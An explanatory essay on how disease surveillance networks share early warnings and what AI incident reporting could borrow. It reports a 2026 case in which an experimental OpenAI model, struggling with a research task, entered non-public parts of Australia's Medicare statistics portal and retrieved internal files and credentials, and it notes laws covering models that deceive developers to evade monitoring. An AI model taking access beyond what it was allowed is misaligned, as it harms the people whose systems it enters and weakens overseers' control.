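# How regional disease surveillance networks share early warnings, and what AI incident reporting could borrow

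## Disease surveillance networks and the problem of reporting AI incidents across borders

A disease surveillance network lets health authorities in different countries tell one another about outbreaks, ideally while the outbreaks are still small enough to stop. In the largest network, which covers nearly the whole world, governments report health threats to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, under a binding set of treaty rules called the International Health Regulations (IHR). Smaller networks link the Pacific islands, the countries along the Mekong river and the states of the African Union. Their members include rich and poor countries, and governments that distrust each other on most other subjects. People who study accidents and misuse involving artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in these networks because a fault in one widely used AI system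 can cause harm in many countries at once, and no body does for AI what WHO does for outbreaks.

### Early warning, by counting and by listening

In public health, an early warning is news of a possible outbreak or other sudden threat that arrives in time for someone to do something about it. Practitioners therefore treat detection and response as one system, and they break the path between them into steps. A nurse's phone call about three children with the same rash is a signal. Somebody then checks it, by ringing the clinic, finding another source or going to look, because plenty of signals turn out to be hoaxes, duplicates or typing errors. A signal that survives the check becomes an event. Officials estimate how far the event might spread and how much harm it might do, and if the answer worries them they raise an alert and send help. (Usage varies. In the routine reporting scheme that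 many African countries follow, "alert" means the first hint and not the last step.)

Signals come from two kinds of surveillance. The first, indicator-based surveillance, is the routine counting of defined diseases or symptoms, which officials watch for unusual rises. The Pacific Syndromic Surveillance System, for example, gathers data on acute fever and rash, diarrhoea, influenza-like illness, prolonged fever and dengue-like illness, according to WHO's *Emerging disease surveillance and response in the Pacific*. These are sets of symptoms, not diagnoses, so a clinic without a laboratory can take part. If a clinic that usually sees five patients with diarrhoea a week suddenly sees forty, officials can check whether the water is contaminated.

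Routine reporting works for conditions listed on the reporting form. *Establishing event-based surveillance system in Nigeria* explains that it does badly with rare but severe outbreaks, such as Ebola or avian influenza, and with new diseases. Event-based surveillance is meant to catch these. Officials collect and check reports, rumours and news about unusual health events from health workers, journalists and villagers.

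*Piloting a mobile early warning alert and response system* describes a project in East and Central Darfur, Sudan, that ran both kinds of surveillance side by side. The counting half covered eight priority conditions. Health workers reported suspected cholera, suspected measles and acute flaccid paralysis (a sudden limpness that may mean polio) immediately, and sent weekly totals for others such as malaria and bloody diarrhoea. The designers left out patients' age and sex to keep reporting simple. The event-based half covered anything unusual, such as clusters of unexplained deaths, chemical spills and animal die-offs. Nobody could have written case definitions for all of these in advance, so this method can pick up threats that a fixed list would miss, but it also produces many reports to check.

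### The IHR and the regional networks

The IHR descend from the international sanitary conferences of the nineteenth century, where governments tried to guard against disease while disrupting trade as little as possible. WHO's member states merged the resulting conventions into one set of regulations in 1951 and renamed it the IHR in 1969. The 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) showed that the rules were badly outdated, and the member states rewrote them in 2005. The new version entered into force on 15 June 2007, according to *International Health Regulations (2005)* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

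The regulations bind 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations*. Most treaties bind only the governments that ratify them, but regulations adopted by the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, take effect for every member that does not object or enter a reservation before a deadline. Each state party must maintain a basic capacity to detect outbreaks and respond to them. It must officially notify WHO of any event with possible international consequences, and it must take part in verification, which means confirming or denying reports that reached WHO from elsewhere. States send these messages through a national focal point, an office that must be reachable at all times. WHO runs the global early-warning function, coordinates the response, and shares what it learns through several channels, including a secure website for states that WHO's *Alert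 and response* calls the Event Information Site. In the gravest cases, WHO's head can declare a public health emergency of international concern.

The IHR do not bind every party in the same way. The most recent amendments took effect on 19 September 2025 for 182 of the 196 parties, so two versions of the rules are now in force. The position of the United States is less clear. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026), the health department's announcement, dates the country's exit from the organization to 22 January 2026. KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025), a briefing that the health policy institute keeps up to date, reports that the administration no longer considers itself bound by the IHR either. However, WHO describes the withdrawal notice as still pending before its governing bodies, and the Verdragenbank entry lists the United States as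 a party with no end date. Leaving WHO does not clearly end a country's obligations under the IHR, because the parties have always included a couple of states outside the organization.

The Pacific Public Health Surveillance Network is a voluntary network that was set up in December 1996 at a meeting held by WHO and the Pacific Community, an intergovernmental development organization, in Nouméa, New Caledonia. Its 21 core members are the health ministries and departments of the Pacific island countries and territories, and they form its governing body. Laboratories, training institutions and agencies can join as allied members. Under the terms of reference reissued in February 2026 (PPHSN 2026), a body of seven core and six allied members coordinates the network. Four of the allied members have permanent seats, including WHO and the Pacific Community, which also acts as secretariat. Three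 governments share each core seat and take turns in a fixed order, serving three years at a time, so each serves once every nine years, whether it is as small as Tokelau, a territory of three atolls, or as large as Papua New Guinea.

Southeast Asia has two overlapping arrangements. The older is a 1997 memorandum between WHO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which made disease control a priority for cooperation between countries. ASEAN later built programmes on emerging infections with China, Japan and South Korea, a grouping known as ASEAN Plus Three. The Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network is smaller and more local. *Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance (MBDS)* (Phommasack, Jiraphongsa and colleagues, 2013), written largely by people who worked in the network, traces it to a 1999 meeting in Bangkok. Its members are Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand, Vietnam and China,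 which takes part through two provinces, Yunnan and Guangxi. The six health ministers signed a memorandum of understanding in 2001 and another in 2007, which renewed the cooperation indefinitely, according to CORDS's *Background and creation of MBDS Foundation* (2014). Governments generally choose a memorandum when they want a written agreement without a treaty, and Phommasack and colleagues say that informal trust drives the network. One senior official from each country sits on the executive board, and Thailand's health ministry houses the secretariat. The Mekong countries are also split between two of WHO's six regions, so neighbours on opposite banks of the river may answer to different WHO regional offices.

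Africa CDC (the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention) is a public agency with headquarters in Addis Ababa. The African Union established it in 2016, after the slow international response to Ebola in West Africa, and all African Union countries are automatically members. In July 2022 the Union changed the agency from one of its technical institutions into an autonomous body. Jerving (2022) reported in *African Union passed statute giving Africa CDC more independence* that WHO's regional office for Africa had raised objections to the change. A secretariat under Jean Kaseya runs the agency, which also has a council of heads of state, a governing board and a 23-member council of technical experts, according to Devex's *Africa CDC takes another step toward greater autonomy*. Africa CDC describes its work as support for member states, including in disease surveillance. African governments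 still have a treaty duty under the IHR to notify WHO of outbreaks, but Africa CDC can now declare a regional emergency of its own, called a public health emergency of continental security.

### Unequal members

A warning costs some governments far more to produce than others, and some have far more say over what happens once it arrives.

In February 2007 a patient with suspected avian influenza moved from a hospital in Vientiane, the capital of Laos, to one across the border in Thailand. A joint Lao and Thai team took specimens on 20 February, and the next day Thailand's national laboratory confirmed that this was the first human case in Laos. Phommasack and colleagues present this as a success for cooperation, which it was, but they also describe the national outbreak-control systems of the late 1990s as weak and understaffed, though Thailand already had a strong tradition in epidemiology.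 Infant mortality is a cruder measure of the gap between the countries' health systems. In 2010 between 42 and 50 of every 1,000 babies born alive in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar died in infancy, compared with 11 to 19 in Thailand, China and Vietnam.

Governments whose people live on tourism or food exports also risk greater economic losses by being candid. Cholera is a constant threat throughout the Mekong region, and reporting it is politically sensitive largely because it may hurt tourism. Before the ministers signed their 2001 memorandum, health officials from the six countries met three times without political cover and were "very reluctant to communicate details", as Dr. Oo of the Mekong network told The Rockefeller Foundation, the network's first donor. A global alarm can make the losses worse, since other governments often respond with travel and trade restrictions, some of them illegal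 under the IHR.

Countries also differ in their influence over WHO, the hub. Seats on its 34-member Executive Board are spread reasonably well across regions, with seven for Africa and eight for Europe, though South-East Asia has only three. But voluntary contributions made up 83% of WHO's revenue in 2024–25, by KFF's figures, and donors often earmark them for particular activities. The United States supplied 15.6% of all revenue in 2022–23, more than anyone else. With that money gone, WHO eliminated almost 3,000 posts, or 22% of its staff, in the first half of 2025. One rich member's decision thus weakened an organization on which every other member relies for warnings. The 2024 amendments created a committee for states parties to follow how the IHR work in practice, but the committee is itself in dispute. On the day it was due to hold its first meeting, Ramakrishnan and Gopakumar (2026)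 argued in *WHO*, a commentary for the advocacy group Third World Network, that the committee's draft rules would weaken states' oversight of WHO's secretariat.

### When a company knows first

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or unexpected behaviour causes harm, such as a coding assistant deleting a firm's database without being asked to. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The same deletion would be a near miss if the system had been backed up an hour earlier. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would allow severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The usual example is giving useful help with making a biological weapon.

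The country where an outbreak happens is normally the one that detects it. Patients go to its clinics, and its officials count them and keep the records. Its government has legal power over the area and a treaty duty to notify WHO. There are exceptions (a traveller may fall ill abroad, or a newspaper may learn of an outbreak before the ministry does), but the IHR are based on this ordinary case.

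AI incidents usually originate outside the country where they cause harm. The first to learn that a model has malfunctioned is usually its developer, the company that built it. Suppose a Californian company's model starts giving wrong doses through pharmacy apps in Kenya, Peru and Vietnam. Each health ministry sees a handful of odd poisonings and has no particular reason to suspect software. The developer has complaints and usage records from all three countries, so it could see the pattern within days. Here the United States is the home state, the country where the developer is based, and the other three are affected states, where people feel the effects. The home state may have had no harm on its territory and may know nothing about the incident.

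In July 2024 a faulty software update from the American security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and financial institutions in many countries. This was not an AI incident, and its cause became public quickly. An AI incident could be harder to recognize, because from the outside it may look like any other outage or security failure, and the model's role may be discovered late or never.

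The International Health Regulations (IHR) put duties on governments and none on companies. For an AI warning to follow the same route, a developer would first have to tell its home government, which would then have to tell the affected states or a common hub. Either the developer or the government might prefer to wait. An affected state that wanted to investigate for itself might have no legal power over the developer and no access to its records. The inequality between members would also take a different form. Any country can have an outbreak, so every party to the IHR may one day have to report one. But only a few countries, chiefly the United States and China, are home to the companies that build the leading models, so most others can expect to be affected states and rarely, if ever, reporting ones. When a company finds a dangerous capability in internal tests, there may be no affected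 state yet.

Writers on AI emergencies already cite the IHR as a model, alongside disaster relief and pandemic planning in general. Their proposals include that each government should name an AI emergency contact who is available around the clock, much like the national focal point the IHR require.

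## Who receives a warning, and how fast: national focal points

The record of national focal points is a good guide to what an AI emergency contact in each government could achieve. The IHR require the focal point to be an office rather than a named person. This matters because turnover among the officials with primary responsibility is about 20% a year, according to WHO's *National IHR Focal Points*. The office sends its government's messages to WHO and passes WHO's messages on to the ministries, ports and clinics that need them. It does not have to detect outbreaks itself, and each government decides who judges how serious an event is.

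### From a hospital in Wales to other governments

Suppose a farm worker in Wales falls ill with what turns out to be a new influenza subtype. A hospital doctor sends a sample to a laboratory and alerts the local public health authority. Under the IHR, national officials should be able to assess an urgent report like this within 48 hours. They use a standard set of questions to assess most events, but they must always notify WHO of a human case of a new influenza subtype, so the laboratory's confirmation is enough to require notification here.

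The Welsh authority then contacts the focal point, which is the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) under the UK government's focal point protocol (2025). UKHSA acts for all four nations, the Overseas Territories and the Crown Dependencies, and no other British body should write to WHO on focal point business. It keeps a phone line and a mailbox open at all hours. Anyone with an urgent matter should phone, then send the details in writing.

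UKHSA must get sign-off from the Department of Health and Social Care before it notifies WHO, and it must do both within 24 hours of laboratory confirmation. For events that need a fuller assessment, the 24 hours start when the assessment ends. If doctors strongly suspect the disease but the laboratory has not finished testing, UKHSA may discuss the case with WHO in the meantime. It may also tell WHO about events that don't meet the criteria for notification, but only after the department signs off.

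The notification goes to a contact point at one of WHO's six regional offices, in this case the European one. WHO uses the Event Information Site to share less urgent news with other countries' focal points, and it phones or emails them about urgent news. However, unless the notifying state agrees, WHO may not make the information generally available to other states until the event meets certain conditions, such as the declaration of a public health emergency of international concern. Once a warning reaches another country, the focal point there has to find the right people in its own government.

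If everyone meets the time limits, WHO hears within about three days of the report reaching national officials. This estimate excludes the days or weeks before any doctor becomes suspicious. It also depends on a prompt assessment, because the 24 hours for notifying WHO start only when the assessment ends. The 48-hour limit on assessment comes from the IHR's list of capacities that states must build, so it is less binding than a deadline for each event, and a government that keeps assessing is not obviously late.

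### How well focal points work

In 2017 WHO held round-the-clock contact details for 98% of focal points. WHO's regional office for the Western Pacific has tested whether they respond almost every year since 2008, in a drill called Exercise Crystal. WHO staff contact each country's focal point, present an invented outbreak and watch what the office does. Goddard, Khut and Samaan (2025) analysed 16 of these drills in *Exercise Crystal*. On average, WHO reached 99% of the participating focal points by email but only 64% by phone. In 2024 it reached 21 of 35 by phone. About 80%, on average, went on to notify WHO of the invented event. These figures probably overstate how well the region would respond to a real outbreak, because they leave out countries that skipped a drill and because those that took part were invited beforehand.

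*A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a 56-question survey sent to all 196 focal points in October and November 2019. At least part of it was answered by 121 of them. Of the respondents, 93% said they were mostly or entirely familiar with their mandatory functions. Their difficulties were more often with their own governments. More than 35% said that officials in other ministries had to clear a notification before it went to WHO. Lack of authority affected how promptly they notified, according to 41%, while 41% named political difficulties and 31% a shortage of staff. Just over half also worried about what WHO would do with the information. More than 10% said their country had no system for keeping the focal point reachable at all times, although the IHR require one.

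The same survey gives a rough idea of speed. The treaty allows 24 hours to notify WHO after deciding that an event is notifiable. Some 69% of focal points said they usually did so within 24 to 48 hours, and 28% said they took 48 to 72 hours.

All of this comes from officials describing their own offices in a study WHO commissioned, and 75 countries did not reply. Only 5% admitted that they had ever decided against notifying WHO of a potential emergency, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". I doubt officials often volunteer this, so I read 5% as a minimum.

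*National focal points and implementation of the International Health Regulations* (Wilson, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) describes what clearance involves, drawing on the survey and 25 interviews from the same project. Other ministries check a draft notification for accuracy and weigh the damage it might do, often without knowing much about the IHR, and many focal points can't send anything until those ministries finish. Some interviewees described understaffed offices where work stalls when somebody leaves or is away. Half of the countries surveyed had no plan to keep training focal point staff. Wilson and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate non-compliance, but waiting a week for approval can do as much harm as being refused it.

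Most focal points sit in health ministries and receive information less reliably from other parts of government. *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (Anema, Druyts and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of 133 focal points, of which 95.5% received surveillance data from health agencies, 58% from agriculture, 17% from national security and 6% from energy. Focal points don't consistently contact other agencies either. When Exercise Crystal simulated a radiological event in 2023, only 17 of 33 participants did so. An AI focal point would depend even more on other agencies, because an AI incident can surface in a hospital, a bank or a power company, and no single ministry receives reports from all of them.

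### The National IHR Authority

The 2024 amendments partly address this weakness. Each state must now have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how it carries out the regulations, and must adjust its laws or administrative arrangements where appropriate (European Commission, *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2024). The focal point still relays messages. As Goddard and colleagues explain, focal points often lack the standing to deal directly with other ministries or initiate decisions, so reviewers recommended a body that would work across the whole government.

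This may not make warnings faster, and the amendments are too recent for good evidence either way. A state may give both roles to one office, and Britain has placed its authority inside UKHSA, which was already the focal point. Under the new articles, neither body can notify WHO without its government's permission, and the British protocol, which takes account of the amendments, still requires the health department's sign-off. A separate authority could even add another office that a notification must pass through. Goddard and colleagues therefore want states to write down and test who does what.

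A one-word change to Article 8 may matter more for speed. Under the old wording, a state that lacked the information to finish assessing an event "may" keep WHO informed about it. The word is now "should", which is still not a firm duty but encourages states to contact WHO before they have complete information.

### The 7-1-7 target

Assessments of outbreak preparedness have mostly looked at what a country has, such as laboratories, plans and trained staff. In 2021 Tom Frieden, a former head of the US disease control agency, and colleagues proposed timing real outbreaks instead. Their 7-1-7 target allows seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the early response. It needs four dates:

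- **Emergence (E):** for a disease not normally present, the day the first patient developed symptoms; for a common one, the day cases rose past a preset level.
- **Detection (D):** the day anyone first recorded the event, in any system.
- **Notification (N):** the day the news reached a public health authority responsible for acting on it.
- **Response (R):** the day the last of seven early actions was complete.

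An outbreak meets the target if it is detected within seven days of emerging, health authorities are notified within one day of detection, and seven early response actions are completed within seven days of notification. These actions are starting an investigation, analysing the risk, confirming the cause in a laboratory, treating patients and controlling infection in clinics, taking protective measures in the community, informing the public and setting up coordination. Notification usually means telling a district or national health office, so a country can meet the one-day target and still be late in telling WHO.

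*Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* (Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues, 2023) applied the target to 41 events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022. Health authorities met the detection target in 54% of events, the notification target in 71%, the response target in 49%, and all three in 27%. The median time to detection was six days, but the longest was 157.

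Bochner and colleagues also asked officials what had caused the delays. Of the obstacles to detection, 61% arose in communities or health facilities, most often because a health worker did not suspect the disease. Of the 32 obstacles to notification, 14 arose at the district, state or similar level and only seven at the national level. Much of the delay therefore occurs before a warning reaches a focal point.

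Thailand has the largest set of results. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026) assessed 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Half of the 827 events with complete dates met the full target. That is about twice the rate in the earlier five-country study, but the rates aren't directly comparable because officials in those countries selected serious events, while the Thai database includes every event that meets national reporting criteria.

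Thai law requires 13 dangerous diseases, including Ebola and plague, to be reported to the authorities within three hours. Officials met the one-day notification target for 95% of events involving these diseases, compared with 73% of events overall. The short legal deadline may have helped, though fear of the diseases probably did too. None of the hotel outbreaks met the full target. Hotels have a commercial reason to keep quiet, but the figures do not show whether that was the cause.

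Results elsewhere are similar. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics* reports that 48% of 58 events in Cambodia met the full target. In Zambia the share was 60% for cholera, which health workers know well, and 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The Zambian sample was only 35 outbreaks, but the difference may matter for AI, where many incidents will be of a kind nobody has handled before.

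### Whether reporting has become faster since 2005

Outbreaks are discovered and made public sooner than they used to be, but it is hard to attribute the improvement to the revised IHR. Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues (2016), in *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014*, studied 347 outbreaks that WHO had reported publicly. The median time from the start of an outbreak was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication. Over the period, the time to discovery fell by about 5.5% a year and the time to public communication by about 2.5% a year.

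Kluberg and colleagues then compared outbreaks before and after June 2007, when the revised rules took effect. Discovery was clearly faster afterwards, but public communication had not changed significantly. When they repeated the comparison using June of other years as the dividing line, discovery improved most around 2005, two years before the rules applied. Some governments may have prepared early. But the SARS outbreak had also frightened them into improving surveillance, and more people were getting online, so the treaty's contribution remains uncertain.

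Public communication is also a poor measure of notification, which usually happens out of public view. *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) measures notification directly, using WHO's records of 296 outbreaks from 2017 to 2019. The median time from the first case until national authorities knew fell from 14 days to four, but the median time from then until WHO knew rose from one day to four.

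So the focal point's step became slower while the step before it became faster. Earlier detection may partly explain the slowdown, because officials who catch an outbreak at five cases have less evidence than officials who catch it at fifty, and may need longer to be sure. Many records also lacked dates. Only 54% of outbreaks that began in 2019 had the dates needed to calculate the time to detection.

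Africa CDC, which does not have to wait for a government to notify it, became much quicker at checking events with official sources over a similar period. The share it checked within 24 hours rose from 22% in 2020 to 71% in 2022, according to *Establishing an early warning event management system at Africa CDC*. But even in 2022, the agency started a response within seven days of notification for only 12% of events.

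### The Medicare statistics portal

An AI incident in Australia in 2026 left an unusually complete record of how news of such incidents travels without a focal point. In June, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. It asked the model to research how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had difficulty finding the answer and gained access to non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) quotes the company's account at length. The model retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached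 anyone's medical records.

In November a minister gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructs the events from those documents. The entries on contacts with the signals agency and with OpenAI come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reports in the Guardian. The last entry is from SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

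| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in California) | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency | 88 |
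| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

By the 7-1-7 measure, detection took about 54 days against a target of seven, and notification about 29 days against a target of one. If OpenAI recorded the incident a few days before 12 August, detection was slightly faster and notification slightly slower. The seven-day response target is harder to apply because nobody needed treatment. Services Australia confirmed the problem within five days of the email, which is within the limit. But Australia took nine days to bring in the offices that coordinate a national response and 14 to inform the public, so it missed the limit on both.

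OpenAI found the incident only when it searched the records of earlier training and test runs for other organisations that its models might have affected. It began that search after another incident, in July, affected Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company then delayed contacting anyone because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He said it had since learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported.

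The warning was also inaccurate, despite the delay. OpenAI wrote in its email of 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but in its statement of 28 September it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An early, rough warning followed by corrections would have given Australia more time and been almost as reliable.

OpenAI apologised in that statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and said it would work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The chair of the parliamentary inquiry, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and began examining whether the access had broken Australian law. It is also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic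 told the inquiry they would welcome such a requirement. AI safety legislation may follow in 2027.

### Which delays a focal point would have removed

An Australian AI focal point could have shortened only the last nine days of this sequence. Senior offices learned of the access 92 days after it happened, and OpenAI sent nothing for the first 83.

It could have done a good deal in the remaining nine days. OpenAI wrote to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the email lay unread for almost 36 hours. Staff opened it on a Friday afternoon and began validating its contents on Monday. Services Australia already had a security centre that worked around the clock, but there was no known route to the people on duty. A duty officer with clear instructions could have started validating the email on Friday evening, phoned OpenAI for its evidence and told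 the Prime Minister's office that a check was under way.

Health focal points are weakest, however, at passing news to the rest of government. Only 55% of those that Packer et al. surveyed thought that most or all of their colleagues in other ministries knew how and when to deal with them. A government that named an AI contact would also need to give that office an agreed list of people to call and permission to call them before the facts were complete.

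The 29 days before the email are a separate problem, because having a number to call does not oblige a company to call it. A reporting deadline might have helped, depending on when it began. If it had begun at the end of an assessment, as the 24-hour limit in the IHR does, OpenAI could have investigated for weeks and still met it. A deadline that ran from the first credible sign of unauthorised access would have required a message in August. The Thai figures give some reason to think that short deadlines can work for kinds of event the law defines in advance.

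A literal copy of the IHR would route OpenAI's report through the US government. A home state's duty to pass on such news would not be entirely new, since British officials read the regulations as requiring states to tell WHO about events with international implications outside their own territory. But this step could delay the warning, because officials in Washington might want to check the report and consider how it would affect an American company, much as other ministries now scrutinise health notifications. It would be faster for the developer to contact the affected state's focal point directly and copy in its own government.

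A shared directory would make this practical. WHO already gives every focal point the contact details of all the others. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. With a directory, a developer in that position would not have to search for the right contact in each country, but the focal points would still have to find and warn any affected private organisations.

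A focal point in Canberra would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the useful evidence was in OpenAI's own records and nobody there had looked. At the hearing, Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the access if OpenAI had not written. The company says it has since expanded its monitoring of internal training and testing. By the time of the hearing, it was also spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search old records for similar incidents.

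## Which events must be reported: decision rules and thresholds

A reporting deadline is useful only if people can tell which events it applies to. Before 2005, the IHR listed only three diseases that governments had to report, according to *Global Public Health Security*. A list is easy to apply, but this one could not have included SARS, because nobody had seen the disease before. The revised rules keep a short list and add four questions for everything else.

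### The IHR decision instrument

The questions are in Annex 2 of the IHR, in an algorithm known as the decision instrument. An official who learns of an event works through it like this:

1. If the event is a case of smallpox, polio from a wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, notify WHO. One case is enough.
2. If it involves cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, West Nile fever, a viral haemorrhagic fever such as Ebola, or a disease of special national or regional concern such as dengue, answer the four questions.
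3. If it is any other event of potential international concern, including one with an unknown cause, answer the same four questions.

Officials ask four questions about an event: is its public health impact serious, is it unusual or unexpected, is there a significant risk of international spread, and is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions? If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Otherwise it doesn't have to notify WHO but can still consult it. Officials should repeat the assessment as the facts change.

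The list in step 2 is meant to stop officials from skipping the assessment because a disease is familiar. Cholera, for example, goes through the same questions as an unexplained rash.

The 2024 amendments changed only the wording of step 3, leaving the four questions and both lists of diseases the same. In the text published by the European Commission, step 3 now specifically mentions clusters of severe acute respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. Officials must assess such a cluster using the four questions rather than report it automatically, as the old wording already required for events of unknown cause.

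The addition plainly refers to COVID-19, which is also a good example to work through. At the end of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan, China, were treating a group of patients for pneumonia of unknown cause. No listed disease matched, so the event enters at step 3. It was unusual because the cause was unknown, and serious because some patients were very ill and nobody could say how many more there would be. With two yes answers, China had to notify WHO whether or not anyone had yet shown that the disease passed between people. *Updating the International Health Regulations* (Patel and George, 2021) recounts that by 23 January 2020 WHO's expert committee knew that it did, and that about a quarter of confirmed cases were severe. All four answers were yes by then, but the committee was still divided over whether to recommend declaring a global emergency, which has a much higher threshold than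 notification.

### Whether officials reach the same answer

Most real events are less clear than this, and the questions leave a lot to judgement. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested how much in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011). They sent ten invented events to 193 focal points, asked which ones a country would have to notify, and received answers from 142. Seven public health experts judged the same events separately, and a verdict counted as the experts' answer if at least five agreed on it.

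Focal points largely agreed about alarming events. For each of six of the ten events, between 76% and 91% said they would notify. They were closely divided on the other four, where the larger group never exceeded 60%. The experts thought none of those four needed notifying, so when focal points disagreed with the experts, it was mostly by reporting too much.

Some of the disputes arose because the questions don't define words such as "serious" and "unusual". Officials considering a moderate rise in dengue could not agree on how large a rise has to be before it is serious. Another case was an infection that no antibiotic could treat. Some officials thought it was unusual, while others apparently expected such infections as drug resistance grew. The question about international spread was the hardest to answer consistently.

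The experts always followed the rule that two yes answers require notification, but 64% of focal points broke it at least once, affecting 15% of all their assessments. On balance, they used their discretion to notify less. Following the rule strictly would have produced more false alarms without catching significantly more of the events that mattered.

This was a paper exercise, so respondents faced no political or economic pressure against reporting, and they may have seen over-reporting as the more respectable mistake. *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) used real events. An investigator applied the four questions to 175 past events involving new, growing or drug-resistant infections, using only what people knew at the time. Three experts then decided, with hindsight, which events had been of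 international concern. The instrument would have required notification of 44 of the 46 that were, but also of 80 of the 129 that weren't, or nearly two false alarms for every real one. The answers on seriousness and unusualness were the least reliable, matching the experts' verdicts in 50% and 58% of cases, compared with 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions.

Edelstein and colleagues considered this acceptable because a missed epidemic does far more harm than an unnecessary email, and because countries notify so rarely. By December 2011, four and a half years after the rules took effect, WHO's secure website carried only 24 events reported by the United States, for example, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half were associated with influenza, and the others included botulism,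 contaminated heparin and an oil spill. If countries started reporting hundreds of events a year, the false alarms would matter more.

Critics mostly want tighter definitions. Patel and George call the criteria vague and suggest benchmarks, such as whether the number of deaths is large for the place and time. They also cite an objection to weighting all four questions equally, since the risk of trade restrictions depends on how other governments behave and not on the disease. Focal points are more content. In the survey for *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations*, 95% said the instrument was usually or always useful, although half wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases. Respondents found it much less suited to events outside their usual work, with 88% calling it fully relevant to smallpox but only 45% to chemical contamination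 and 27% to disease in animals. Thresholds would make the answers more consistent, but they can't be set in advance for diseases that don't exist yet.

### What AI laws require developers to report

The International Health Regulations (IHR) cover events that *may* become an international emergency, while most reporting duties in AI laws begin only after somebody has suffered a defined harm.

The European Union's AI Act contains two duties to report incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Both use the term "serious incident", which the Act defines as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental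 rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). A voluntary Code of Practice specifies how developers that sign it should meet Article 55, with deadlines that depend on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, with shorter limits for deaths and the most serious events, according to *EU AI Act Serious Incident Reporting*, a practical guide for companies. The provider must report sooner if it establishes that its system probably caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete report first, as Taylor Wessing (2025) explains. These rules avoid a weakness in the IHR, where the 24 hours start only when the assessment ends. However, the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National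 Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), so Article 73 will apply to few if any systems until then.

In the United States, no federal law clearly requires developers to report. *AI Goes OffRipt* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes three state laws that do: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They share essentially the same definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of it, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

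| Rule | Applies from | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
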